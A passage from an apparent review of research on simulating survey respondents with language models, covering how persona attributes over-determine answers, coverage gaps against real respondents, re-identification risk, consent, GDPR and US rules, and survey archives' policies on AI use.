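In another experiment, the researchers hid the three attributes that had mattered most for each question. For life satisfaction, these were how the person felt about household income, health and main activity. The researchers first deleted these lines from the prompt. In a separate test, they replaced the values with "not recorded", in case shortening the prompt had an effect of its own. The two methods gave similar results, with GPT-5-mini changing 53% to 54% of its answers, compared with 29.5% when the same prompt was run again. The variation explained by the persona fell by about half, from 0.427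 to 0.230 with deleted lines and 0.219 with replaced values.

Answers became less varied when attributes were hidden. The share of the most popular option rose from 45% to 55% on average, and by more than 26 percentage points for life satisfaction. The remaining 28 attributes gained some influence, but they made up for only 14% to 19% of what the hidden ones had contributed. In an earlier run that hid only the most important attribute, the second most important became the most important on 13 of the 15 questions.

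Gaps in survey records are a problem for personas built from them. If a respondent skipped the questions on health and income, the model still gives a definite answer about life satisfaction, usually the most common one, without showing that anything was missing. The experiment used only GPT-5-mini, so Gemini may behave differently.

### Opinions that go together too neatly

Over-determination has a consequence for a person's set of answers as a whole. If the same few attributes decide many answers, those answers will rise and fall together. The participation ratio measures this:

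$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

The formula is the one for effective sample size, with the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the correlation matrix in place of the weights. Each eigenvalue is the amount of variation along one independent pattern of answers. If the answers to two questions have a correlation of $r$, the eigenvalues are $1+r$ and $1-r$, and the formula gives $2/(1+r^2)$. This is 2 if the answers are unrelated, 1.6 if the correlation is 0.5, and 1 if one answer determines the other.

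For the 15 questions in Suchecki and Florès' study, the ratio was 9.67 among people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. These ratios correspond to a typical correlation between two answers of about 0.20 among people and 0.36 to 0.38 among simulated respondents. The models answered each question in a separate prompt, so earlier answers couldn't have influenced later ones. The stronger correlation must come from the persona and from what the model associates with such a person.

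Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found the same pattern in a much larger set of models, comparing 28 of them with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitudes. Political scientists call the degree to which a person's opinions on one issue predict those on another "constraint", and the simulated respondents had substantially more of it than Americans do. Controlling for demographic traits reduced constraint far more among simulated respondents than among people. Much of the excess therefore seems to come from the models treating opinions as a package that belongs to a demographic type. The models put too much weight on the main dimension of opinion and lacked the smaller ones, which would capture combinations such as being conservative about crime and liberal about divorce.

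Training a model on a group's own writing does not solve this either, at least on evidence from an older model. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested Phi-3-mini, a small model from 2024. It compared giving the model persona prompts with training it on Reddit posts by members of a group, such as Germans' answers on a forum where people ask Germans questions. The test covered ten groups and 193 questions from the World Values Survey. When questions were taken one at a time, the trained versions were closer than the persona prompts to the human answer distributions for eight of the ten groups.

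The advantage disappeared when Williams and colleagues looked at which questions vary together across groups. They computed the correlation between every pair of questions in the human data and in the simulated data, then correlated the two sets. Prompting scored 0.63 and training 0.59, while two halves of the human sample scored above 0.99. When they combined the questions into 12 broad topics, the scores fell to 0.36 for prompting and 0.45 for training. Prompting also made answers less varied than people's, and training often made them more varied.

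This score uses each group's average answers, so it misses how each person's answers go together. If the answers to each question were shuffled among a group's members, one woman's view on religion could end up with another's view on taxes, and the score would stay the same. Researchers have proved this and proposed a measure that compares whole respondents.

### Real people without a simulated counterpart

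Yusuke Kumagae and Masahiro Kaneko introduced the respondent coverage gap in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*. It treats a person's complete set of answers as a point. The distance between two people is the average difference between their answers, from 0 if they agree on everything to 1 if they are at opposite ends of every scale. For each real person, one finds the nearest simulated respondent. The measure is then

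$$\text{RCG} = \frac{d^{95}(\text{people} \to \text{nearest simulated respondent})}{d^{95}(\text{people} \to \text{nearest other person})},$$

where $d^{95}$ is the 95th percentile, the distance that 95% of people stay within. A value of 1 means that the simulated respondents are as close to real people as a second human sample would be. Higher values mean that some people have no simulated counterpart.

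A toy case with four people and four yes-or-no questions shows how it works. The simulated respondents answer yes-yes-no-no, no-no-yes-yes, yes-no-yes-no and no-yes-no-yes.

| Person | Answers | Distance to nearest other person | Distance to nearest simulated respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | yes, yes, yes, yes | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Ben | yes, yes, yes, no | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Cleo | no, no, no, no | 0.25 | 0.50 |
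| Dan | no, no, no, yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On every question, half the people and half the simulated respondents say yes, so comparing answer distributions shows no error. But the people form two camps, and no simulated respondent is close to Ann or Cleo. With so few people, we can use the largest distance in place of the 95th percentile, and the gap is 0.50/0.25 = 2.

A companion measure takes the distance from each simulated respondent to the nearest real person and divides it by the distance from each real person to the nearest other real person. In the toy case it is 1. If the model had produced four copies of Ben, the coverage gap would be 4, because Dan disagrees with Ben on everything, and the companion measure would be 0. Kumagae and Kaneko use the term "contraction" for this pattern, in which the simulated people are believable but there are too few kinds of them. A companion measure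 above 1 means that a model produces people unlike anyone in the survey.

One study tested six models on 100 questions each from the American parts of the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies. Each persona had up to eight attributes, and the model generated 100 respondents for every combination of attributes. For comparison, the study also generated respondents with two simple statistical methods. The first draws each answer independently, in proportion to how often people gave it, as if combining the answers of different people into one respondent. The second, a Gaussian copula, also makes the answers to each pair of questions about as correlated as they are among people.

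| | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| A second human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent draws | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Six models after calibration | 1.13–1.15 | 1.18–1.23 |

All six models did worse than combining respondents' answers at random. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the researchers scored the statistical methods against the same people those methods had learned from. Also, all 100 respondents in a group shared one persona, so the model had to supply the variety itself. Personas made from full records would differ from one another and might well leave smaller gaps.

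Calibration changes just enough simulated answers to make each question's answer shares match the human ones. On the World Values Survey, it removed between a third and a half of each model's excess over 1. The rest must come from how the models combine answers, since the shares now match.

More reasoning helped a little. GPT-5.4-nano's gap shrank mainly when Kumagae and Kaneko switched reasoning on at the lowest level, and less as they raised the effort further. On the election survey, this model at high effort and two stronger ones, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had gaps slightly smaller than that of independent draws, by 0.004 to 0.016, but still larger than the copula's. The improvement came with more contraction. Including all of a simulated respondent's earlier answers in each prompt, instead of up to three, lowered the gap in every case, but never to the copula's level. Pew's tests of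 individual accuracy also showed little benefit from more reasoning, with similar match rates at low, medium and high effort.

Simulating more respondents is an inefficient way to narrow the gap. With 10,000 simulated respondents for every 100 people, three open models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while independent draws had reached 1.00. If the trend continued, the models would need at least half a million simulated respondents to reach 1.00.

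Personas in product research also resemble one another more than they resemble real users. In *The Persona Fidelity Gap*, personas built from real users' histories ranked items correctly 72% to 85% of the time, but only 4.6% to 9.4% of the real users had a persona close to them. On a similarity measure with a maximum of 1, personas within a group scored 0.94 to 0.99 with one another and 0.56 to 0.68 with real users.

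### A test with a workplace questionnaire

Psychologists usually add up answers into scales and study how the scales relate, so errors in how answers combine can directly affect their conclusions. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 37 models on a 68-item questionnaire about change at work, engagement and performance, which 263 Lithuanian employees had completed in 2020. The models received up to 11 facts about each of 100 of these employees, such as age, role and sector, and completed the questionnaire for them.

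A similarity score from 0 to 1 combined five comparisons with the human data: answer distributions, correlations, the reliability of a scale, the indirect effect of attitudes on performance through engagement, and group differences. The best model, MiniMax-M3, scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula fitted only to data from the other 163 employees scored 0.82, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. MiniMax-M3 would score higher than the copula if group differences and the indirect effect were given more weight.

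A simple classifier could tell every model's simulated respondents from real ones almost without error, but could not do so for respondents generated by a copula. A regression trained on simulated employees predicted real employees' answers worse than guessing the average would, with an $R^2$ of −0.14, compared with 0.28 after training on people. The simulated data also contained statistically significant indirect effects on four of seven paths where the human data show none.

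The models reproduced group differences well. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė switched only a persona's role between employee and manager, its answers moved by 0.49 of a human standard deviation on average, close to the difference of 0.46 in the real data. Changing the gender moved answers by 0.06, and the real data show no clear gender difference. These results are consistent with over-determination, because a model can reproduce the average difference between managers and other employees and still make managers' answers too similar to one another.

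Higher reasoning effort raised the scores of three of the six models and lowered the scores of the other three. Averaging the answers of all the models gave a score of 0.56, worse than any single model's score, because averaging removes the differences between people that the test measures.

The sample is small, three quarters of it are women, and the employees answered during Lithuania's first Covid lockdown. Giving the copula the 11 facts did not improve its score, so they contain little information about the answers. The audit is therefore a weak test of what a model could do with a richer record. It is stronger evidence that a researcher who already has some human answers to a questionnaire can generate more respondents at least as well without a language model. A copula cannot do this for a new question, because it has no answers to learn from.

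## How much of a respondent's record the model needs, and how easily it identifies someone

Including more of a respondent's record in a persona may make it resemble them more closely, but it also makes them easier to identify. The principle of data minimisation allows an organisation to use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Anyone building survey personas therefore has to ask which fields and answers they could leave out of the prompt without making the results worse.

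### How ordinary answers single someone out

Suppose the 1,000 respondents of a survey fall into the 240 combinations of sex, age band, education and region from the earlier example, with about four people in each. If $n$ people spread evenly over $C$ combinations, the chance that a given person shares theirs with nobody is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)^{n-1}.$$

With 240 possible demographic combinations, about 15 of the 1,000 people (1.5%) are unique. Eight questions with four options each allow $4^8$ = 65,536 combinations of answers, which alone would make 98.5% of people unique. Demographics and answers together allow about 15.7 million combinations, which would make practically everyone unique.

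Real people are less unique than this because their answers are neither evenly spread nor independent. If nine in ten people say yes to each of eight unrelated yes-or-no questions, 43% of people say yes to all eight. Correlated answers reduce the number of patterns further. Someone who wants the government to provide health insurance probably also wants it to provide medical care, so the second answer does little to set that person apart.

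*Necessary for What?*, the November 2026 audit by Aspen Wang, Yen Yu Shan and Lun-Wei Ku, counted how many of 1,000 members of Pew's panel were unique in a public file of 6,878 people. Region, sex, age group and education made 0.1% of them unique. Eight of their answers made 18% unique. That is far below the 90% that the formula gives for 65,536 equally common patterns, partly because some of the questions had only two options. The four demographic fields and eight answers together made 90% unique.

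The jump from 0.1% and 18% to 90% occurs because demographics separate people who gave the same answers. Suppose someone shares all eight answers with 20 other people. If those 20 are spread over 240 demographic combinations, there is a 92% chance that none of them has the same demographics as that person. Demographics alone can also tell most people apart if there are enough of them. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), only 2% to 3% of 5,441 randomly drawn demographic profiles were duplicates.

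### k-anonymity and three ways to protect a record

The standard measure of this kind of exposure comes from *k-Anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002). A file's quasi-identifier is the set of attributes that also appear in outside sources and could therefore link a row to a person. A file is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifier values in it occurs at least $k$ times. Sweeney's example lists the race, year of birth, sex and partial postal code of eleven patients. Every combination occurs at least twice, so $k$ is 2.

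The example also shows a weakness. Two of the rows describe Black women born in 1965 in the same area, and both women have hypertension. A neighbour who knows that one of them is in the file can't tell which row is hers, but still learns her diagnosis.

Data holders have several tools for making records harder to trace, and three of them matter here:

- **Suppression** removes values or whole fields, such as religion. Nobody can then use that field to find a person, or to compare religious groups.
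- **Swapping** exchanges values between respondents. The totals stay the same, but a row no longer reliably describes one person.
- **Synthetic records** describe invented people whose statistics resemble those of the real population. They preserve only the relationships that the generating software has captured.

### Unique in a file, or known by name

Even when a row is unique in a file, identifying the person requires linking it to another source or already knowing something about them. In Sweeney's best-known case, a Massachusetts agency had released medical data on about 135,000 state employees and their relatives, without names but with birth dates, sex and postal codes. Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars and found that only one voter on it matched the governor on all three, which identified the governor's medical record. Sweeney had earlier estimated from 1990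 census data that these three attributes probably made 87% of Americans unique.

Survey files usually contain broader categories. Wang and colleagues estimate that the median respondent matches about 1.5 million American adults on the four demographic fields. With ten fields, the number falls to about 21,000, although 13% of respondents match fewer than 1,000. A panel member who is unique among 6,878 people is therefore usually far from unique in the country, at least before their survey answers are added. Those answers can't be matched against voter lists, which don't contain people's views on topics such as health insurance.

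Even so, identification remains a risk. *SP 800-188* (2023), guidance on releasing government data from the American standards institute NIST, notes that relatives, friends and colleagues may know enough about someone to recognise them. It advises agencies to assume that people anywhere in the world may keep trying to re-identify a released file. It also warns that the trait that makes someone vulnerable can make them stand out, especially in a small area. It gives the example of a pregnant, unemployed veteran, who is much easier to find in one Maryland county than in all of North America. Li's *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports that AI agents have already re-identified some participants in a released interview dataset.

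A respondent's privacy is also at risk even if no one learns their name. Because Pew's file is public, anyone who sees a prompt with four fields and eight answers could usually match it to a single row and read the rest of that person's answers.

### What a longer record adds for individuals

The evidence on how much a longer record helps is mixed. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a study of interview-based digital twins, provides the most favourable evidence. Its current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and 150 questions from the General Social Survey. Given only demographics, the model matched 60.4% of people's answers, hardly better than always picking the most common answer (59.3%). It matched 69.3% when given their other survey answers, 69.4% when given a two-hour interview, and 72.8% when given both.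 When people answered the questions again two weeks later, they matched their own answers 79.5% of the time.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, in which a long record barely improved accuracy. They subtract each question's average human answer and measure how much of the remaining variation the model predicts. The share rises from 0.10% with no personal information to 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the person's answers to over 500 questions. The full record therefore doubles the share that demographics give, but the share is still very low. A regression trained on the record and on other people's answers reached 9.00%, so the record does contain useful information.

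Much of the disagreement probably comes from how relevant the respondents' earlier answers were to the test questions. Park and colleagues gave the model answers from the same survey as the test questions, after removing those that overlapped with the test, while Peng and colleagues asked about new topics. In a related dataset, Ahn and colleagues found that the model recovered far more of what was particular to a person on questions about policy support than on other questions. The model also matters, and Park and colleagues used a much newer one.

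Demographics and earlier answers also overlap in what they predict. Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, had nine small open models predict the positions of users of a debate website. On a score where guessing gives about 50, the models averaged 56.0 when given demographics, 56.5 when given a user's earlier positions, and 57.8 when given both. In some categories, adding demographics to the earlier positions made predictions worse.

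Giving a model both kinds of information is a poor tradeoff. Once it has one kind, adding the other improves its predictions only slightly but makes respondents much easier to identify.

### Giving the model someone else's profile

Wang and colleagues tested whether the model needs a respondent's own demographic profile or would do as well with any plausible one. Adding or removing the profile wouldn't show this, so they kept each respondent's answers fixed and changed the profile next to them. They used two American surveys: a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality, with 1,000 respondents and 63 test questions, and the 2023 International Social Survey Programme module on national identity, with 1,513 respondents and 27 test questions.

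For each test question, the model saw eight of the respondent's other answers, selected by a fixed rule that did not depend on what the person had said. Depending on the version of the test, it also saw the respondent's own 15 demographic fields, the same 15 fields from a randomly chosen respondent, or no profile. On the Pew survey, other versions used a census record or a synthetic persona. These substitutions correspond to swapping and synthetic records. Eleven open models, five of them from before 2025, answered both surveys, and three hosted models answered only the Pew survey. A regression trained on other respondents' answers to the same question showed how much a method could learn from the same information.

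The table gives the Pew results for the open models. The last two columns are for the median model. A group difference counts as real if it is at least 5 percentage points and statistically clear in people's answers. It counts as reproduced if the simulated answers show a difference in the same direction that meets the same conditions.

| Profile added to the eight answers | Predictions for individuals | Population estimates, points closer to the survey | Real group differences reproduced |
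|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 22.6% |
| The respondent's own, 15 fields | better in 8 of 11 models | 0.74 | 41.8% |
| A random respondent's, 10 fields | worse in 8 | 0.38 | 10.7% |
| A census record, 10 fields | worse in 8 | 0.81 | 12.9% |
| A synthetic persona, 4 fields | worse in 7 | 0.77 | 18.0% |

Giving the models a respondent's own profile only slightly improved their predictions of that person's individual answers. The median model's error fell by 3% on the Pew survey and 1% on the other survey.

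**Population estimates** improved by less than one point when the model was given the real profile. That gain is trivial, because the estimates were 22 to 51 points off without any profile, compared with about 2 points for the regression. A census record gave about the same gain without disclosing anything about the respondent. More invented detail made the estimates worse, and a persona with nine fields left them less accurate than no profile at all.

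The respondent's own profile made a large difference only for group comparisons, where any other profile was worse than none. This makes sense because the researcher still sorts respondents by their true attributes, and a false profile pulls their answers towards some other group. Even so, the regression reproduced 41.8% of the group differences without any profile, the same share as the median model with one. With the profile, the regression reproduced 82.2%.

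The median result understates how much newer models have improved. The median model's simulated differences were about a fifth of their real size, but those of Gemma 4 31B, one of the newest models tested, were typically 85% of real size, closer than the regression's 74%. Gemma still reproduced only 60% of the differences, so its errors vary more from one comparison to the next than the regression's do.

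### Does the model use the person or the label?

The random profiles also made another test possible. Suppose the model receives Carol's eight answers with the profile of a 25-year-old man. A researcher can then group the model's answer with those for young people, to match the profile, or with those for people over 60, to match Carol's true age. If the model relies on Carol's eight answers, real age differences should appear when the researcher groups the model's answers by respondents' true ages. If the differences appear mainly when the researcher groups by the profiles shown, the model is relying on the profile instead.

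The median model's answers reproduced 36% of the real differences between groups in the Pew survey and 25% in the other survey when Wang and colleagues grouped them by the profile shown to the model. The figure fell to 12% in both surveys when they grouped the same answers by respondents' own attributes. Income is the clearest example. People with incomes of at least $100,000 are 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account. The gap between simulated respondents with these two income labels was 51 points, but it was only 2 points when the same answers were grouped by people's actual incomes.

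Some label-following is reasonable, because a model given a false high income in the profile has no way to detect that it is false. The regression followed the labels too, but it also drew more on the answers. When grouped by respondents' own attributes, its predictions reproduced 27% of the differences in the Pew survey, compared with 12% for the median model. In the other survey, they reproduced only 15%, which was close to the median model's result.

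The result undermines the common practice of validating simulated respondents by checking that they reproduce known group differences. On the Pew survey, 80% of the differences that a model reproduced with the right profiles also appeared with the wrong ones when the simulated respondents were grouped by label. A model can therefore pass much of this check while using little of the information about individual respondents.

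### Why religion and ethnic origin do worst

Labels work well for questions about people's own circumstances, such as debts and savings, but less well for questions about attitudes, such as what the government should do. When Wang and colleagues divided the Pew questions this way, the median model reproduced 76% of the real differences in circumstances but only 22% of those in attitudes. The regression reproduced 92% and 77%, respectively. Attitudes are harder to predict from labels because they vary widely within every group, while circumstances follow fairly closely from income, age and education.

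Between religious groups, the median model typically showed differences in circumstances at 63% of their real size and no differences in attitudes. In the national identity survey, it showed differences by ethnic origin at 1% of their real size. Of the differences that did appear, about a quarter of those by religion and almost half of those by ethnic origin were in the wrong direction, compared with one in nine overall. For instance, Roman Catholics are 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models made atheists more likely to say so. Six models reversed the real difference between people of Mexican and English origin on whether American ancestry is important for being truly American.

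The regression reversed neither comparison, which suggests that the models bring these associations from their training text and not from the respondents' answers.

The models did poorly on religion partly because of the mix of questions. Of the 172 real differences between religious groups in the Pew data, 145 concern attitudes, compared with about half of those between income groups. But even among attitudes alone, the models reproduced only 18% of the differences between religious groups. The national identity survey asks almost only about views, so it can't show how well the models would reproduce differences between ethnic groups on questions about circumstances. The models don't fail on ethnicity in general, since in the Pew survey they reproduced 46% of the differences in attitudes by race or ethnicity, more than for any other attribute in that comparison.

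Religion and ethnic origin are also among the categories of personal data that European law protects most strictly. People who disclose this information therefore give up the most privacy, but their portrayals are among the least accurate.

### Hosted models

The finding that a census record is good enough for population estimates does not clearly hold for two of the hosted models, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-4.1. GPT-6.1 Terra's estimates moved 2.5 points closer to the survey with the respondent's own profile, but only 0.8 points closer with a random respondent's profile, and there was no clear gain with a census record. The census record made GPT-4.1's estimates worse. Both models also gained about twice as much as the median open model in predicting individuals. Claude Haiku 5.5 was more like the open models, and its population estimates improved as much with a random respondent's profile as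 with the respondent's own.

A researcher using one of the two GPT models therefore has more reason to include the real profile, but doing so sends it to an outside company. Wang and colleagues sent the hosted models only data that was already public. Fröhling and colleagues ran all their personas with models on their own machines to avoid leaks. Running a model locally need not reduce accuracy much. Gemma 4 31B, running on a researcher's own hardware, reproduced 60% of the real group differences, compared with 59% for GPT-6.1 Terra.

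### Deciding what to leave out

Wang and colleagues give a testable definition of necessity. A profile is necessary for an estimate if the estimate is better with that profile than with no profile or with any profile that doesn't describe the respondent. A single field is necessary if removing it makes the estimate worse. The table shows their results on the Pew survey as they removed fields.

| Demographic fields | Respondents unique on the fields alone | Unique on the fields and eight answers | Real group differences reproduced |
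|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 94.5% | 100% | 41.8% |
| 10 | 46.6% | 99.5% | 40.0% |
| 7 | 6.5% | 93.6% | 34.5% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 90.4% | 31.3% |
| None | | 18.0% | 22.6% |

Removing a field mainly hurt comparisons between the groups it defines. When the profile lost religion, for example, the median model reproduced 13% of the differences between religious groups, down from 23%. A researcher can therefore limit the profile to the attributes the study will compare. But if the prompt contains the eight answers, cutting the profile from 15 fields to four still leaves nine in ten people unique.

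For group comparisons, it may be better to leave out the respondent's survey answers. Seven of the models were also run with the full profile and no answers, and the median model reproduced 40.4% of the group differences in the Pew survey, compared with 41.8% when eight answers were included. Few people would be unique on a profile of four to seven fields with no answers, but Wang and colleagues did not test such profiles. Predictions for individuals would probably be less accurate without the answers.

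For organisations that want to simulate their own respondents, they propose an audit on questions that people have already answered:

1. List the estimates that the simulated survey will report and how accurate each has to be.
2. Run the model with the answers alone, with the respondents' own profiles and with reassigned ones.
3. Group the answers from the reassigned profiles by label and by true attribute, and compare the result with a regression on the same data.
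4. For each attribute and type of question, count the real differences that the model reproduces, misses and reverses.
5. Among the versions that are accurate enough, choose the one that discloses least. If none is good enough for a group comparison, collect a small number of human answers and use them to correct the estimate.

The fourth step matters because average error can hide reversed group differences. With the right profile, Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, came closer on average to the real group differences in the Pew survey, but it reversed 104 more of them than it had without a profile.

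The audit itself creates a disclosure risk, since its second step puts every respondent's real profile into a prompt. An organisation that wants to limit disclosure should run the audit on its own machines, but the results from the two GPT models show that its findings may not carry over to a hosted model. The audit also covers only old questions, and label-following may be stronger on new ones.

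## Consent, data protection law and the rules of survey archives

Whether anyone may put a respondent's record into a prompt depends on what the survey promised its respondents, on data protection law, and on the terms under which the researcher got the file. An audit can show which version of a persona reveals the least about the respondent, but not whether using the record is permitted.

### What surveys promised their respondents

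NORC's *For Survey Participants* page tells people selected for the General Social Survey that their answers are "combined with those of other people" and that "All published results will be in summary form." It also says that this is not a marketing survey and that NORC does not sell or share their information. For its seventh wave, the World Values Survey instructed interviewers to explain that the survey is a non-commercial academic programme, that taking part is voluntary and anonymous, and that responses "will be used in a generalized format only". Australians who took part in 2012 got a stricter promise that their information would "not be used for any other purpose", according to the Australian National University's *World Values Survey* page.

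None of this wording mentions AI. It also can't be taken quite literally, because both surveys publish their microdata and researchers have worked with individual answers for decades. The sensible reading is that researchers may look at single records but should publish results only about groups.

On that reading, a researcher can have a model answer as Carol and 2,000 others and keep the promise by publishing only the totals. Publishing a mock interview with Carol would break it, even though she never said any of it, because the text describes one person. A commercial panel is harder to defend, because a firm that builds simulated consumers from these records and sells their answers is doing market research with data from people who were told the survey was not for marketing.

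Safety tests are the least clear case. An evaluator might have Carol's persona ask an AI assistant how to poison a neighbour's dog. Looking for faults in the assistant is arguably research in the public interest, and the evaluator can report aggregate results such as a refusal rate. But the test attaches a request that Carol would probably find repugnant to her real age, church attendance and politics. If the evaluator published the transcript and someone recognised her, it could damage her reputation, which is a harm under the ICC/ESOMAR (2025) international code for market researchers.

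In the Lithuanian workplace study, use of the data went beyond the original consent wording as reported. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report that the 2020 consent statement explicitly mentioned academic reuse of "de-identified aggregated data". They later released the individual records, without names, for non-commercial use, and gave real profiles to the models they tested. They add that the original author, who is one of them, confirmed permission for the release. The full consent statement may be broader than their summary, but the original author's permission cannot replace the respondents' consent.

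### Is simulation a new use?

One can argue that simulating survey respondents is an ordinary reuse of their data. Survey organisations archive microdata so that others can study questions nobody had thought of, and they cannot realistically ask everyone interviewed in 1981 for permission again. Statisticians have also long used records to predict answers that people didn't give. Estimating a respondent's missing income from the answers of similar people is not very different from having a model predict her view on divorce. If nobody can identify her and no decision about her depends on the result, it is hard to say what she loses.

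The opposing argument is that a persona can produce new first-person statements on any subject. Carol could skip any question in the interview and refused to give her income, but her persona will name a figure if asked. Simulated respondents may also replace the kind of survey she agreed to support, although NORC tells participants, "Your opinions cannot be replaced by anyone else." Rothschild and colleagues argue that people should know in advance about anything that could reasonably affect their willingness to take part, and note that Americans' views of AI are generally unfavourable. Some respondents might therefore have refused if they had known about the simulation.

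Most digital twins so far are so inaccurate about individuals that they would reveal almost nothing about Carol. Defenders of reuse could point to this, but it is a weak defence because a false statement next to someone's real details can also do harm. They could better argue that imputed incomes are also invented for real people, and few object because those incomes are only used to calculate totals.

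That reply seems right for studies that report only totals. It does not work for a digital twin sold as a stand-in for one person, or for published conversations with a persona. In those cases the researcher should ask the respondent for consent first.

### The General Data Protection Regulation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable living person, but not anonymous data. Under Recital 26, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, taking into account cost, time and available technology. A survey record is therefore personal data if someone could realistically link it to a name, but not merely because it is unique in the file.

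In *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that whether coded data are personal can depend on who holds them. They can be personal for an organisation that holds the key, but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. Survey responses can therefore be personal data for a survey team that keeps its panel members' addresses, but may not be for a researcher who downloads the public file.

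According to IHSN's catalogue entries, which cover waves up to 2008, World Values Survey users get only anonymous data, and each national team had to check its own files before depositing them. Files that passed this check may not stay anonymous, because a few background facts and answers are enough to single out most people, and AI agents have already re-identified some participants in an interview dataset.

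If the data are personal, three rules matter most for personas:

- **Purpose limitation.** Under Article 5, an organisation may collect data only for specified purposes and may not use them later in an incompatible way. The same article treats later scientific research and statistics as compatible, provided that the researcher applies the safeguards in Article 89, such as using no more data than necessary.
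- **What counts as research.** Recital 159 calls for a broad interpretation that includes technological development and privately funded work. A systematic safety study therefore has a good claim to the exemption, even inside a company. A firm that sells answers from simulated consumers has a weaker one, though it might argue that it produces statistics.
- **Special categories.** Article 9 forbids the processing of data on political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one exception. Another covers research, but only on the basis of EU or national law with suitable safeguards, so the same study may be lawful in one member state and not in another.

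Carol's church attendance and party leaning would both fall under Article 9, as would part of almost any record from a social survey. A researcher who gets records from an archive also needs their own legal ground and cannot rely on the research exemption alone. The University of Bremen's *Checklist for Legally Compliant Use of Generative AI Services* applies these rules to prompts by having users confirm that they have not entered other people's personal data without legal authorisation, such as written consent that allows AI processing.

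### The American rules

The Common Rule is a set of regulations, shared by US federal agencies, on research with human subjects. It applies mainly to research that these agencies conduct or fund, so it usually does not cover a company testing its own model with its own money.

Under the Common Rule, a study involves human subjects if the researcher interacts with living people, or obtains private information about them and can readily tell whose it is. Someone who downloads a public file without names normally does neither, and so does not need consent. Research with identifiable records is exempt from most requirements if the records are publicly available. It is also exempt if the researcher stores the information in a form that does not readily identify anyone, does not contact the people it describes and does not try to re-identify them.

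This test is easier to pass than the European one because it depends on what the researcher can readily find out. Rothschild and colleagues warn that AI complicates it, because a model may infer sensitive attributes or help to re-identify people in data that seemed anonymous. If so, those people may still count as human subjects.

Since 2019, the revised rule has also required consent forms for studies that collect identifiable information to state whether researchers may remove the identifiers and reuse the data without asking again. Respondents have therefore had some notice about reuse, but the form doesn't have to mention AI.

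### What the archives allow

Archives have gone further than the law, mostly by treating an upload to an AI company as sharing the data with a third party. ICPSR (2024), the large American archive, divides language models into three types. Type 1 models retain what users enter, for any purpose, so users may not enter any ICPSR data. An institution licenses Type 2 models under a contract that forbids retention, and users may enter public-use files. Type 3 models are also isolated from the internet, and users may enter restricted files as well. Users still need ICPSR's permission for Types 2 and 3, and they may not have the model make connections that would help identify people.

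The policy gives GPT and Llama as examples of Type 1, which is misleading because the type depends on how someone runs a model. Llama is an open model that anyone can run on an isolated computer.

Several studies have added their own rules, and the Health and Retirement Study, which follows older Americans, has the strictest. Its *AI and LLM Use Policy* (2026) rules out all three types for person-level data, even for public files. Users may show a model the codebook or summary statistics and have it write analysis code, but they may not keep data files in a folder that an AI code editor automatically indexes, a risk many researchers probably overlook.

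MIDUS, a long-running study of midlife in the United States, changed its terms on 16 March 2026. Anyone who downloads the public files now agrees not to upload them to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot or similar platforms that do not guarantee confidentiality or non-retention, according to ICPSR's *Using AI with MIDUS, NSHAP, Add Health and Other NACDA-hosted Data*. NSHAP, a study of older Americans' health and social lives, sets the same ban in its *AI Policy Statement* (2026) and decides case by case on the other two types.

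In Germany, GESIS expressly prohibits using its data with online generative AI and considers an upload to ChatGPT a transfer to third parties. The ban extends beyond German surveys because GESIS also distributes the European Values Study. GESIS is phasing in these new terms by the end of 2026. They replace "academic research and teaching" in its *Usage regulations* (2023) with the broader "scientific use" and allow commercial use of some openly accessible data.

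The two surveys that appear most often in this field have no AI clause in their own terms. In its *Terms and Conditions*, NORC asks users of the General Social Survey to cite the survey and to make "responsible use" of the data. The World Values Survey requires non-profit use and forbids redistributing the files. It also explicitly bans commercial use of its trend file, according to the catalogue record for Haerpfer, Inglehart and colleagues (2024), *World Values Survey (1981-2022). Trend File WVS1-7 Trend File*.

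| Data | Permitted use with language models | Date of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| ICPSR, public-use files | Services that keep no input, and isolated models, with permission | December 2024 |
| ICPSR, restricted files | Isolated models only, with permission and a suitable security plan | December 2024 |
| MIDUS, public-use files | No public AI platforms; otherwise ICPSR's rules | March 2026 |
| NSHAP | No public AI platforms; other requests case by case | April 2026 |
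| Health and Retirement Study | None with person-level data | August 2026 |
| GESIS | No online generative AI; other AI use very restricted | Phased in by the end of 2026 |
| General Social Survey, from NORC | No AI rule; "responsible use" | 2026 edition of the terms |
| World Values Survey | No AI rule; non-profit use, no redistribution | Undated; same terms in February 2023 |

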